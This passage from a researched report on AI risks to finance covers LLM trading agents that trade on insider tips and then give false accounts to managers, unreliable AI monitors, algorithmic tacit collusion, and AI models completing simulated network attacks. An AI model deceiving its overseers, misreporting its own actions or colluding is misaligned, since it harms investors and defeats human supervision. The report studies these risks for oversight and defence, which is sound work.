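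Shkolnikov tested variants of the scenario on two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured which answer each model favoured before it gave one. Both were more inclined to hide the tip when Amy did not already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Their answers therefore depended on whether a lie could mislead her, which does not fit the coin-flip explanation. However, the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, and it shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen when the question was phrased negatively.

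Other results fit role-play better. Telling the models to maximise returns made both more inclined to hide the tip, even when hiding it would lose the money. A trader who wanted the money would have told the truth in that case. The models also didn't readily work out the deception for themselves. Compared with giving them only a motive, telling them to leave out the source raised Gemma's inclination to conceal it by 48 points and Qwen's by 24.

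The distinction makes little practical difference to a bank. A bank would also give its agent a role, a profit target and a manager, and the manager would get a false report wherever the motive came from. Shkolnikov accepts that deception without intent can do harm, and gives the example of old poker programs that cost gamblers money.

The artificial scenario is a bigger problem for estimating how often this would happen at a real bank. The researchers chose a situation with strong temptation, and the 31% applies only to similar situations. An agent that sees only public prices may never get a tip, while one that reads the email of a bank's merger team might see tips every week. The complaint that the original researchers tested only one model is now much weaker, because the behaviour has appeared in several other model families.

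### Supervising an agent by reading its reports

Suppose a bank's trading agent misbehaved at the single-agent rates that Onyame and colleagues found. In 1,000 such situations, it would trade on the tip 354 times. A manager who read every report would learn of about 33 of these trades, and of another 11 by questioning the agent directly. The other 310, or 88% of the trades, would stay hidden. A better model might trade on the tip far less often, but the manager couldn't tell from the reports whether it had.

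The bank's records would contain both Sally's message and the order, as long as the agent could not alter them. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend tracking what agents do with resources as well as what they write. In their simulated firm, the AI manager almost never threatened in writing to take capital away from a trader, but it divided the capital more unequally when the firm's founder attached consequences to poor results.

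Using a second AI model to check the reports is unreliable. Luo and colleagues asked four models to audit 128 orders that their simulation had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 when it saw the order, the rules and the state of the account, and 19 when it also read the trader's explanation. When it was also told to check the order, it accepted 2. The other three models wrongly accepted between 12% and 20% of the orders without the explanation, and reading it made no clear difference. In a separate test on market manipulation, a simple statistical program trained on 900 labelled examples beat all four models.

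Trading limits are easy to enforce because a computer can check each order against them and block any that breaks them. An order based on a tip can look the same as an honest one, since only the information behind it makes it illegal. The bank therefore needs a record of everything the agent read. It could then rerun the same morning without the tip, which is impossible with a human trader. If the agent bought the shares in 80 out of 100 runs with Sally's message and in 5 out of 100 without it, the message was the main reason for the trade, whatever reason the agent gave in its report.

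Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, is more pessimistic and argues that people may be unable to state an AI agent's goals fully or verify them from outside. The paper recommends separating markets to preserve a human fallback. Brunnermeier may be right about goals, but a compliance department mostly needs to know what the agent did and which information it acted on. Rerunning the model can often show this, but not if the supplier has since changed or withdrawn it.

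Training can also reduce the problem. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, then used small honest models to guide the larger ones. Lasting deception fell from 31% to 6% of runs for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams, with little loss of ability on standard tests. A bank would still need its own records to detect the remaining cases.

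Outside supervisors are further from the trade and depend heavily on what the bank sends them. If an agent writes the first account of each trade, a false reason could reach the bank and then the authority without any person lying. If many banks used similar models, their reports might contain similar falsehoods, and comparing the banks would not expose them. So far, few asset managers let AI trade, so authorities still have time to decide which records they want firms to keep.

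They also have to decide who pays when an agent does harm. According to Radiocor's *Bce*, an Italian news-agency report, Lagarde asked Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, at the ECB's forum in Sintra in June who would be liable if an AI agent stole money, lied and tried to cover it up. She suggested the designer, the developer or the owner. Chatterji replied that no single company could settle the matter and that it needed a legal framework, like the rules under which card companies normally refund victims of card theft.

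## Trading programs that learned to collude without communicating

The Brussels Times doesn't name the research behind Lagarde's example of collusion, but its description closely fits *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a 2025 working paper by finance professors Dou, Goldstein and Ji. They found that trading programs could earn more than competition would allow "without agreement, communication, or intent".

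Economists call collusion without communication tacit collusion. Two petrol stations on the same road can collude this way if each keeps its price high because it expects the other to match any cut. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how trading works, treats tacit collusion as the leading concern about trading programs that learn.

### Why trading less can earn more

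Petrol stations collude by charging high prices. Traders who know something about an asset collude by placing small orders, which is less intuitive.

The simulated market had two such traders, or speculators, who knew exactly what an asset would be worth at the end of each period. They learned this through legal research, not from a tip as in the insider-trading experiment. Noise traders bought and sold at random. Another group of investors ignored the news and bought more when the price was low, as a pension fund might. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price and takes the other side of any leftover orders, saw the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders but not who had placed them. At the end of each period, the asset expired, like an option, and a new one replaced it.

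Suppose investors expect the asset to be worth €100, but the two speculators know it will be worth €112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by €1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises to €108 and each makes €4 a share, or €16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises to €106 and each makes €6 a share, or €18,000.

This arrangement is fragile because either speculator can gain by breaking it. One who buys 4,500 shares while the other sticks to 3,000 pushes the price to €107.50 and makes €20,250, leaving the other with €13,500. If both buy more, they end up competing again.

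### When cheating doesn't pay

Collusion can last if a cheater expects to lose more later than they gain today. The discount factor, δ, determines how much the later losses matter. It is the value today of €1 of profit in the next period. If δ is 0.9, €1 in the next period is worth 90 cents today, and €1 in the period after that is worth 81 cents.

Under a grim trigger, a trader who cheats on a collusive arrangement is punished permanently. For example, a trader might earn 10 in each period of collusion and 15 in the period when they cheat, but only 6 in every period after that because the rival competes forever. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a grim trigger in a model of two sellers.

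Colluding forever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that collusion lasts if 10 is at least 15(1 − δ) + 6δ, which means that δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. The general condition is:

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

For the two speculators, the threshold is (20,250 − 18,000)/(20,250 − 16,000), or about 0.53.

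Professional traders pass this test easily, because at an interest rate of 5% a year the daily discount factor is above 0.999. But they have trouble noticing when someone cheats, because they can't see each other's orders, only a price that noise traders also move. If a rival would notice cheating only one time in ten, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.56 to 0.93, even without counting the cost of false alarms.

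### Trial and error

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. The programs had no model of the market and no information about who they were trading against. Each program kept a table that scored 15 order sizes in each of 3,100 situations, defined by the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value.

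After each trade, a program updated one score. The new score was 99% of the old one plus 1% of a fresh estimate. That estimate was the profit just made plus 0.95 times the best score in the situation that followed, so an order that made money now could still get a low score if it led to worse trading later. The programs chose orders at random at first and gradually switched to those with the highest scores.

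The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and waited until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

### Learning to punish

When there was little noise and many investors ignored the news, the programs learned a milder version of the grim trigger. They placed small orders as long as the last price had moved only moderately with the asset's value. If the price had moved too far, as it would after a rival's large order, both programs traded aggressively in the next period and less aggressively in the one after.

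Nobody designed the two programs to collude. They gave large orders the best scores early on, when each program's rival was choosing at random. Once both always placed large orders, profits shrank and those scores fell. Through occasional experiments, the programs then found that small orders were more profitable after a moderate price move. Small orders also kept the next price move moderate, so the programs kept placing them. After a big price move, trading aggressively was still the best response.

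To check that this was punishment, the researchers forced one trained program to place a larger order for a single period. That program gained and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and lost. An unexpected noise order could also set off the punishment. The programs ignored one equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, but responded about equally strongly to orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%. The best evidence was that the programs' extra profit disappeared when the researchers hid the last price from them.

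The programs' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. A cartel of two earns only an eighth more than two competitors do, so the programs made roughly 10% more than they would have by competing. In the €112 example, this is like each speculator buying 3,500 shares, which brings the price to €107 and earns each of them €17,500.

### Too cautious after bad luck

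When noise is high, a program can learn little from the price about what a rival did, so punishment can't work. The programs still made more than competitive profits, through what the researchers call "artificial stupidity".

If a program places a large buy order just as noise traders also buy heavily, the price jumps and the program loses money. Its score for large orders drops, so it stops placing them and the score is never corrected. If the noise traders sell instead, the program makes a big profit and its score for large orders rises too high, but it keeps placing them and the score comes back down. Only bad luck has a lasting effect, and it affects large orders most. Every program ends up trading too cautiously, which increases the others' profits.

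When the researchers forced one of these programs to trade more aggressively, it made more money and its rival did not react. The program then went back to its smaller orders anyway.

The same bias appeared when few investors ignored the news, whatever the level of noise. The market maker then concentrates on getting the price right, and speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. The price again becomes poor evidence of what a rival did. The table shows average profits and losses per period in one example of each kind of market. The third market is much smaller, so its amounts can't be compared with those of the others.

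| Investors who ignore the news | Noise | Source of extra profit | Each program's profit | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Low | Punishment | 54 | Investors who ignore the news: 108 |
| Many | High | Learning bias | 54 | Investors who ignore the news: 88; noise traders: 20 |
| Few | Any level | Learning bias | 0.54 | Noise traders: 1.08 |

Whichever way the programs colluded, more collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. In the €112 example, competition leaves the price €4 below the true value. Collusion at the level the programs reached under low noise would leave it €5 below, an error a quarter larger. A pension fund that sold would then receive €107 instead of €108, without noticing the loss.

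That is unfair to the fund, but it is not a crisis. Collusion could make a crash worse, because forced sales do more damage in a less liquid market. But the researchers did not simulate a crash, and they leave bubbles and crashes to future work. So their study supports Lagarde's warning about distorted prices much better than her warning about amplified shocks.

### Would it work in a real market?

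Most real markets have far more than two informed traders. In the €112 example, the threshold for δ rises from 0.53 with two speculators to 0.75 with ten and 0.96 with a hundred. Patient traders could still meet it, but each order would be such a small part of the total that cheating would be very hard to notice. Dou and colleagues tested two to nine speculators and found that collusion weakened as the number rose, although with low noise the decline began only at four. Collusion therefore seems unlikely in a large company's shares and more plausible where a few specialist firms dominate, as they might in a thinly traded option.

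The programs also learned far too slowly to be trained on a live exchange. At one trade a second during American trading hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion would take over 8,000. The researchers point out that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets instead. But each firm's program would then learn against simulated rivals and trade against real ones only later, whereas the programs in the study learned together.

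Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a small language model to set prices and found that its behavior depended heavily on the rival it trained against. After training against copies of itself, it charged a fixed markup regardless of what its rival did. After training against a program that copied its last price, it kept its price high but never punished a rival. After training against a program that often undercut it, it learned to match price cuts.

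The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Pairs trained against the price-copying program and pairs trained against the undercutting program both made about one and a half times the competitive profit. Only those trained against the undercutting program punished a 10% price cut, and they held prices up and made such a cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. A supervisor who saw only prices and profits could not have distinguished the two kinds of pairs. The result also suggests that collusion is a greater risk if competing firms use the same trained model.

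Tran and Yu tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one trader to cheat in the copy and comparing how its rival behaved in the two versions. With Q-learning traders, they found the learning bias again. The traders were almost as cautious as a cartel, but the rival never reacted to cheating, and cheating once earned the cheater an extra 23% of a normal period's competitive profit. With less noise, the rival reacted weakly and cheating was still profitable. Their market had no investors who ignored the news, so these results fit the earlier finding that punishment can't sustain collusion in such a market.

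The bias disappeared when the programs also updated the scores of orders they had not placed. Collusion caused by this bias is less worrying in the long run, because a firm that fixes its own program earns more at its rivals' expense. Collusion sustained by learned punishment would be more durable, because a firm that leaves the arrangement loses money.

### Language models as sellers and traders

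A firm can ask language models to trade without first training them in this way. In Tran and Yu's trading market, none of the models punished a rival unless the researchers told them to, and none made more than competitive profits. Some appeared to trade as cautiously as a cartel only because they didn't increase their orders when the market was larger.

In the price-setting task, GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine agents that retaliated. It matched a 10% price cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The tests didn't include the best models of late 2026, which may be better at working out when collusion is profitable.

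Keppo and colleagues found more collusion in an experiment with sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. They made a seller patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise its profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | About 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
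| Five patient models | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller patient model | 21% |

Collusion almost disappeared with five sellers, which is reassuring for busy markets. Differences in patience, data and type of program also weakened it, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) likewise found, in an experiment with five buyers and five sellers, that groups of different models were not always less collusive than groups of one model. Pressing the agents to make more profit made them collude sooner and more strongly.

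The two sets of results disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Keppo and colleagues looked mainly at prices, arguing that a high price harms customers whatever caused it. Tran and Yu looked for punishment of price cuts, because high prices can also come from sellers misreading their market. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) also warns that high profits alone don't prove tacit collusion. Keppo and colleagues are right about the immediate harm, but punishment affects how long that harm lasts. If nobody punishes price cuts, the first seller to try one will find it profitable.

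As with herding, there is little evidence from live markets. The closest evidence comes from German petrol stations. Keppo and colleagues cite research by Assad and others, who found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. But petrol stations display their prices to everyone and have few rivals nearby, which makes collusion much easier than on a stock exchange.

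### Collusion without an agreement

American and EU competition law ban firms from agreeing to limit competition, and EU law also covers looser coordination. But firms may watch their rivals and respond to what they do. This is sensible for people, who usually need to communicate to collude and so tend to leave evidence. Dou and colleagues point out that AI collusion largely escapes laws based on communication and shared intent, even though its effects are similar to those of human collusion.

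Market-abuse law doesn't easily cover this kind of collusion. It bans insider trading and orders that mislead others or push a price to an artificial level. EU authorities can sometimes act against such orders without proving intent, but the programs' orders were genuine purchases and sales based on legitimate research. The harm came from the trades they did not make, and no law requires a trader to buy more shares than it chooses to, such as 4,000 instead of 3,500.

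Some people think the law is right to leave this alone. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, a newspaper column about the study, Brown (2025) asked, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" Brown's objection is fair against calling the learning bias collusion, since each program is making a mistake. It is weaker against learned punishment, which makes cheating unprofitable, as threats do within a cartel.

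Authorities can already act when an algorithm helps firms coordinate. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms can't escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming an algorithm. The US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, focused on how the landlords shared information. The 7% result in the table, where one seller had less data, gives some support to limits on data sharing, but such limits would not stop two firms from separately building programs that learn from public prices.

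Researchers have made many of the proposals for that harder case. Keppo and colleagues suggest encouraging firms to use different algorithms and checking whether a merger would give more sellers the same pricing goals. They also found that telling a model to avoid collusion affected its behaviour. Limiting what programs can remember might stop them from learning to punish each other, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could strengthen the learning bias.

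Reading what the agents write would not be enough to detect collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which even the model with the most faithful written reasoning kept prices above the competitive level. Tran and Yu found that several models wrote about price wars they never started.

Tran and Yu's own test, which forces a program to cheat in a copy of the market, looks more useful. EU rules already require firms to test their trading algorithms before using them, so authorities could add this test. But a firm would need its rivals' programs to run it properly, so an exchange or an authority would have to host them all.

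The authority would also need to decide what counts as failing, because competing firms also respond to each other's prices. In Tran and Yu's pricing market, a seller that cared only about its current profit would still lower its price by roughly 30% to 45% of a rival's cut, while the models that punished price cuts matched them in full. A legal limit would have to lie between the two, and one set too low would penalize firms for competing.

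## The simulated 32-step cyberattack

A cyberattack can stop a bank's payments in an afternoon, while collusion between trading programs costs investors money gradually. Lagarde's main evidence on cyber risk was a simulated 32-step attack on an imaginary company's network. The latest frontier models had completed the attack, but those from late 2025 had not.

The test is almost certainly The Last Ones, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The ESRB's July note *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) makes the same comparison and names the test. It reports that the late-2025 models completed an average of 34% of the attack, or about 11 steps.

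### An imaginary company with twenty computers

The Last Ones is a cyber range, an isolated computer network built to test attack and defence. It has about 20 computers in four separate parts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The AI model starts with a connection to the network but no login, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Its goal is to take over the network and steal data from a protected database.

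Early steps involve exploring the network, and later ones involve stealing logins and moving between computers. The steps form a chain, so a model that gets stuck at step 11 scores 11, even if it could have managed step 12. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and uses those to measure progress.

Each run has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, or roughly 75 million English words. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, cost about $85 in computing, far less than twenty hours of an expert's time. AISI found that the best models were still making progress when the budget ran out, so an attacker willing to spend more might get further.

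### How often the models finished

The table lists the published results on The Last Ones, roughly from the oldest models to the newest.

| Model | Published | Complete runs | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from late 2025 | July 2026 | None | About 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
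| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | None reported | About 11 |

The April figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the May figures come from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack.

Lagarde's statement is therefore true of the best runs but not of every run. The ESRB's version also overstates the improvement, because it compares the older models' average with the newer models' best result. If we compare averages, the share of the attack completed still doubled in about half a year, from 34% to 69% with the first version of Mythos Preview.

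Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but its runs varied widely. It completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got. Mythos Preview seems to have gotten past a difficult series of steps in some runs and stalled there in the rest.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that finishes half the time would finish three or fewer runs out of ten in about one of six such tests, so the difference between 3 and 6 completed runs could be partly luck.

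A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if the attacker can try again. If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. At a real bank, however, a failed attempt might alert the security staff, who would then be expecting the next one.

AISI also tracks progress on shorter tasks. It estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so this test can no longer measure how good they are.

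### Networks with better defences

The Last Ones is an easy target. Nobody watches the network or tries to stop the intruder, and it lacks much of the security software that companies normally use. The model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms, and it starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. For these reasons, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

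A large bank is a much harder target because it may have tens of thousands of computers, separate payment systems and a security team on duty all night. So when Lagarde spoke, the 32-step test was good evidence that AI could carry out a long attack without human help, but weak evidence that it could break into a large bank.

AISI then built harder ranges with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's intelligence service GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, including software that automatically blocks suspicious activity. Its designers left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find an unplanned one. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published two months after Lagarde's speech, two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

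| Model | Successful runs on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The times and costs are from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The five hours in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) is probably the length of the fastest run.

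Twelve successes out of twelve are much stronger evidence of reliability than three out of ten. A model that succeeded 80% of the time would have a 7% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Lagarde's claim about completing every step somewhat overstated what the models of spring 2026 could do, but by December the best models were reliably completing a harder task.

Zorz lists several reasons not to equate the simulated attack on Zero Energy with an attack on a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work. It had also turned off one of the network's protections for technical reasons, and a set-up error gave the models an easier start than intended. The software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most organisations depend on.

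Some of the differences probably make real companies easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees who might open a fraudulent email and no forgotten old servers still running, while banks have many of both.

The most important omission is a team that responds to intrusions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a fair chance to notice and stop it. Zero Energy could not show whether the model could stay hidden that long, or finish sooner if it had to, which is the question that matters most for a bank.

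Criminals also need access to a capable model. Developers can monitor customers and block misuse of a model that runs on their own computers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

That gap has roughly held since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a Chinese model, whose developer released the parameters in November, with an Anthropic model from June. The Chinese model matched the Anthropic one on three ranges with better security than The Last Ones, though neither completed the hardest range. Still, by the end of 2026 a criminal probably no longer needed a restricted model to repeat the 32-step attack.

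### From weeks to hours

The estimate that Lagarde passed on also appears in the July note, where the ESRB wrote that current models can "reportedly" shorten the time between the first use of a security hole and widespread automated attacks from weeks to hours. The ESRB was describing what models can do, and had not measured the speed of real attacks.

The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), adopted on 25 June, gives a similar estimate for an earlier stage, writing a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security hole). Human experts used to need days or weeks to do this, while frontier models can do it in minutes or hours.

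Banks have relied on attackers being slow. A researcher who finds a security hole usually tells the software company privately and gives it about 90 days to prepare a patch, an update that closes the hole. The patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to see where the hole was. Skilled people used to need a long time to turn that clue into an attack, and banks tested and installed the patch in the meantime.

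A fixed schedule works well only if that delay is long. Suppose a bank installs patches every 30 days, and software companies release them at random times in between. If attackers need 21 days to start attacking everyone, the bank is exposed only when a patch comes out in the first nine days after an installation. If they need six hours, the bank is exposed after nearly every patch release.

In general, if a bank installs patches every T days and attackers need a days, with a smaller than T, then a share (T − a)/T of patches leaves the bank exposed, for (T − a)/2 days on average. Multiplying the two gives the average exposure per patch:

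(T − a)² / 2T

| Bank installs patches | Attackers need three weeks | Attackers need six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 1.4 days | 14.8 days |
| Every 7 days | None | 3.3 days |
| Every day | None | 7 hours |

The bank that installs patches monthly has changed nothing, but its exposure has grown about tenfold. It would have to install them more than once a week to return to its earlier level of exposure.

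The sum overstates the danger in one respect, because attackers have so far used only a small share of known holes, and many holes are in systems that outsiders can't reach. The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy reflects this. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours.

Patching within hours is hard for a bank, since a faulty patch can stop payments. Suppose a team can test two patches a day, or 40 in a month of 20 working days. If AI helps researchers find more holes and 100 patches arrive that month, the team must install 60 untested or leave those holes open. The ESRB describes this choice in its warning. The Bank of England has made a similar point, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*. It expects firms to patch faster and more often,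 which could cause disruption if they manage the changes badly.

Banks normally deal with a backlog by patching the most serious holes first. That works less well against AI, because models can combine several minor holes into one serious attack.

The danger to the whole financial system comes from shared software. If a hundred banks use the same program and patch it on the same weekend each month, one exploit could work against all of them until the next patch. The ESRB points out that the system has stayed stable partly because attacks rarely succeed and seldom overlap. If an attacker needs weeks to adapt an exploit to each bank, later targets have time to hear about the first attack, but they may not if the attacker needs only hours.

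### The attacks of autumn 2026

By November 2026, some evidence had come from real attacks. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used software designed for companies to test their own security, which lets AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. They ran it on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to other models.

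*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers access to a network that they could use later. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use the tool.

The NCSC found that the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited only familiar weaknesses, with tools that ordinary attackers already had. Their noise also makes them easy to detect, although future tools may be quieter. Good ordinary security could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

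This supports Lagarde's general concern about cyber risk better than it supports the weeks-to-hours estimate. The estimate is about the race between attackers and defenders that begins when someone finds a new vulnerability or a company releases a patch. In the autumn attacks, many victims had been vulnerable for months or years, so the attackers didn't need to be fast. Monthly patching would have been fast enough, and some of the weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key, had nothing to do with patches.

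On 3 November, NCSC officials said researchers were finding far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later the agency announced the marked rise in attacks. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old vulnerabilities and had not yet made much use of the newly found ones.

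The attacks also fall well short of what the best models did on Zero Energy. This may be because few criminals had access to such models, or because simpler methods were enough. The autumn attacks are a poor guide to those of 2027, because open-weight models capable of harder methods will be easier to get, and attackers will have more reason to try those methods if organisations fix the familiar weaknesses.

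The reports show that attacks have become cheaper, which matters to the ESRB because more attackers can now afford to target a bank. The attacks hit organisations in many sectors, but the reports describe no bank failure or breakdown in payments, so this does not amount to a systemic crisis.

### What defenders gain

The same models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. In his November speech, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. AISI also tried frontier models on a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems within two weeks.

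Defenders have some lasting advantages. A software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one patch can protect every customer. An exploit loses most of its value once the flaw is patched. The ESRB expects models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as it says earlier technologies did.

In the short to medium term, it predicts that attackers will gain more than defenders. Attackers need only one way in, and they don't mind if an exploit crashes the computer it runs on. A bank has to keep its systems running while it repairs them, wait for suppliers to fix software it can't change, and maintain old programs that were written without attacks in mind. Small banks are at a further disadvantage because they pay as much for a security specialist as large banks do.

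David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, likewise thinks that attackers will benefit more at first, because AI systems that defend a network on their own are not yet reliable enough. The agency hopes this will change. According to Futurescot, it wants some AI agents to look for weaknesses while others detect and contain break-ins as they happen. A bank that used them would find it hard to decide how much to let them do. An agent that can disconnect a suspicious computer in a second could stop an attack that a human team would miss, but it could also disconnect the payment system by mistake.

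How long the attackers' advantage lasts will depend more on how fast organisations install fixes than on how fast AI finds security flaws. The ESRB expects the benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years. Releasing a thousand fixes at once makes a bank less safe until it installs them, because attackers can learn from the fixes which flaws it still has.

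## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Installing updates quickly protects a bank from attackers, but updates sometimes cause damage themselves. On Friday 19 July 2024, the American security software company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed millions of Windows computers.

Lagarde used the outage to introduce her worry about dependence on a few AI companies. According to ПРАЙМ's *Глава ЕЦБ предупредила о риске потери доступа к ИИ в Европе* (2026), a Russian news report that cites Bloomberg, she said the cancelled flights and disrupted bank systems had already shown the danger of concentration. She thought that once almost every institution relied on a few AI models, or the companies behind them, to adjust trading strategies or find weaknesses in its systems, losing access could badly destabilise the financial system.

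AI did not cause the outage. CrowdStrike's product includes AI, but the faulty file belonged to a separate part that follows rules written by the company's engineers.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on each customer's computer and checks for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect and block almost anything the machine does. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

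New versions of CrowdStrike's sensor went through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, the company sent out small files of detection rules so it could respond quickly to new methods of attack.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the problem began in February 2024, when a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the early rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests also used wildcards there, so they didn't reveal the mistake.

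On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which had a specific value in the 21st field. A checking program approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values. The sensors then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. The code did not stop them from reading past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

Restarting did not fix many of the computers. The sensor loads early to catch malicious software that also starts early, so they crashed again before they could download a corrected file.

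This was an ordinary programming mistake. It became a worldwide outage because CrowdStrike sent the file out without a staged rollout. If the company had tried it on 1% of customers first and waited an hour, perhaps 1% as many computers would have crashed. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. However, customers in the later stages wait longer for protection, which matters more as attackers get faster.

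### Ten days of repairs

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million Windows devices by then. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to large organisations that other people depend on.

The outage affected financial firms unevenly. Customers of Capitec, a South African bank, had trouble paying by card and using its app. Some customers of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia couldn't make instant transfers. The London Stock Exchange's news service, which companies use to publish announcements, stopped working, but share trading continued. Computers running Linux or macOS weren't affected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. This probably limited the disruption, since many trading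 and payment systems don't run on Windows.

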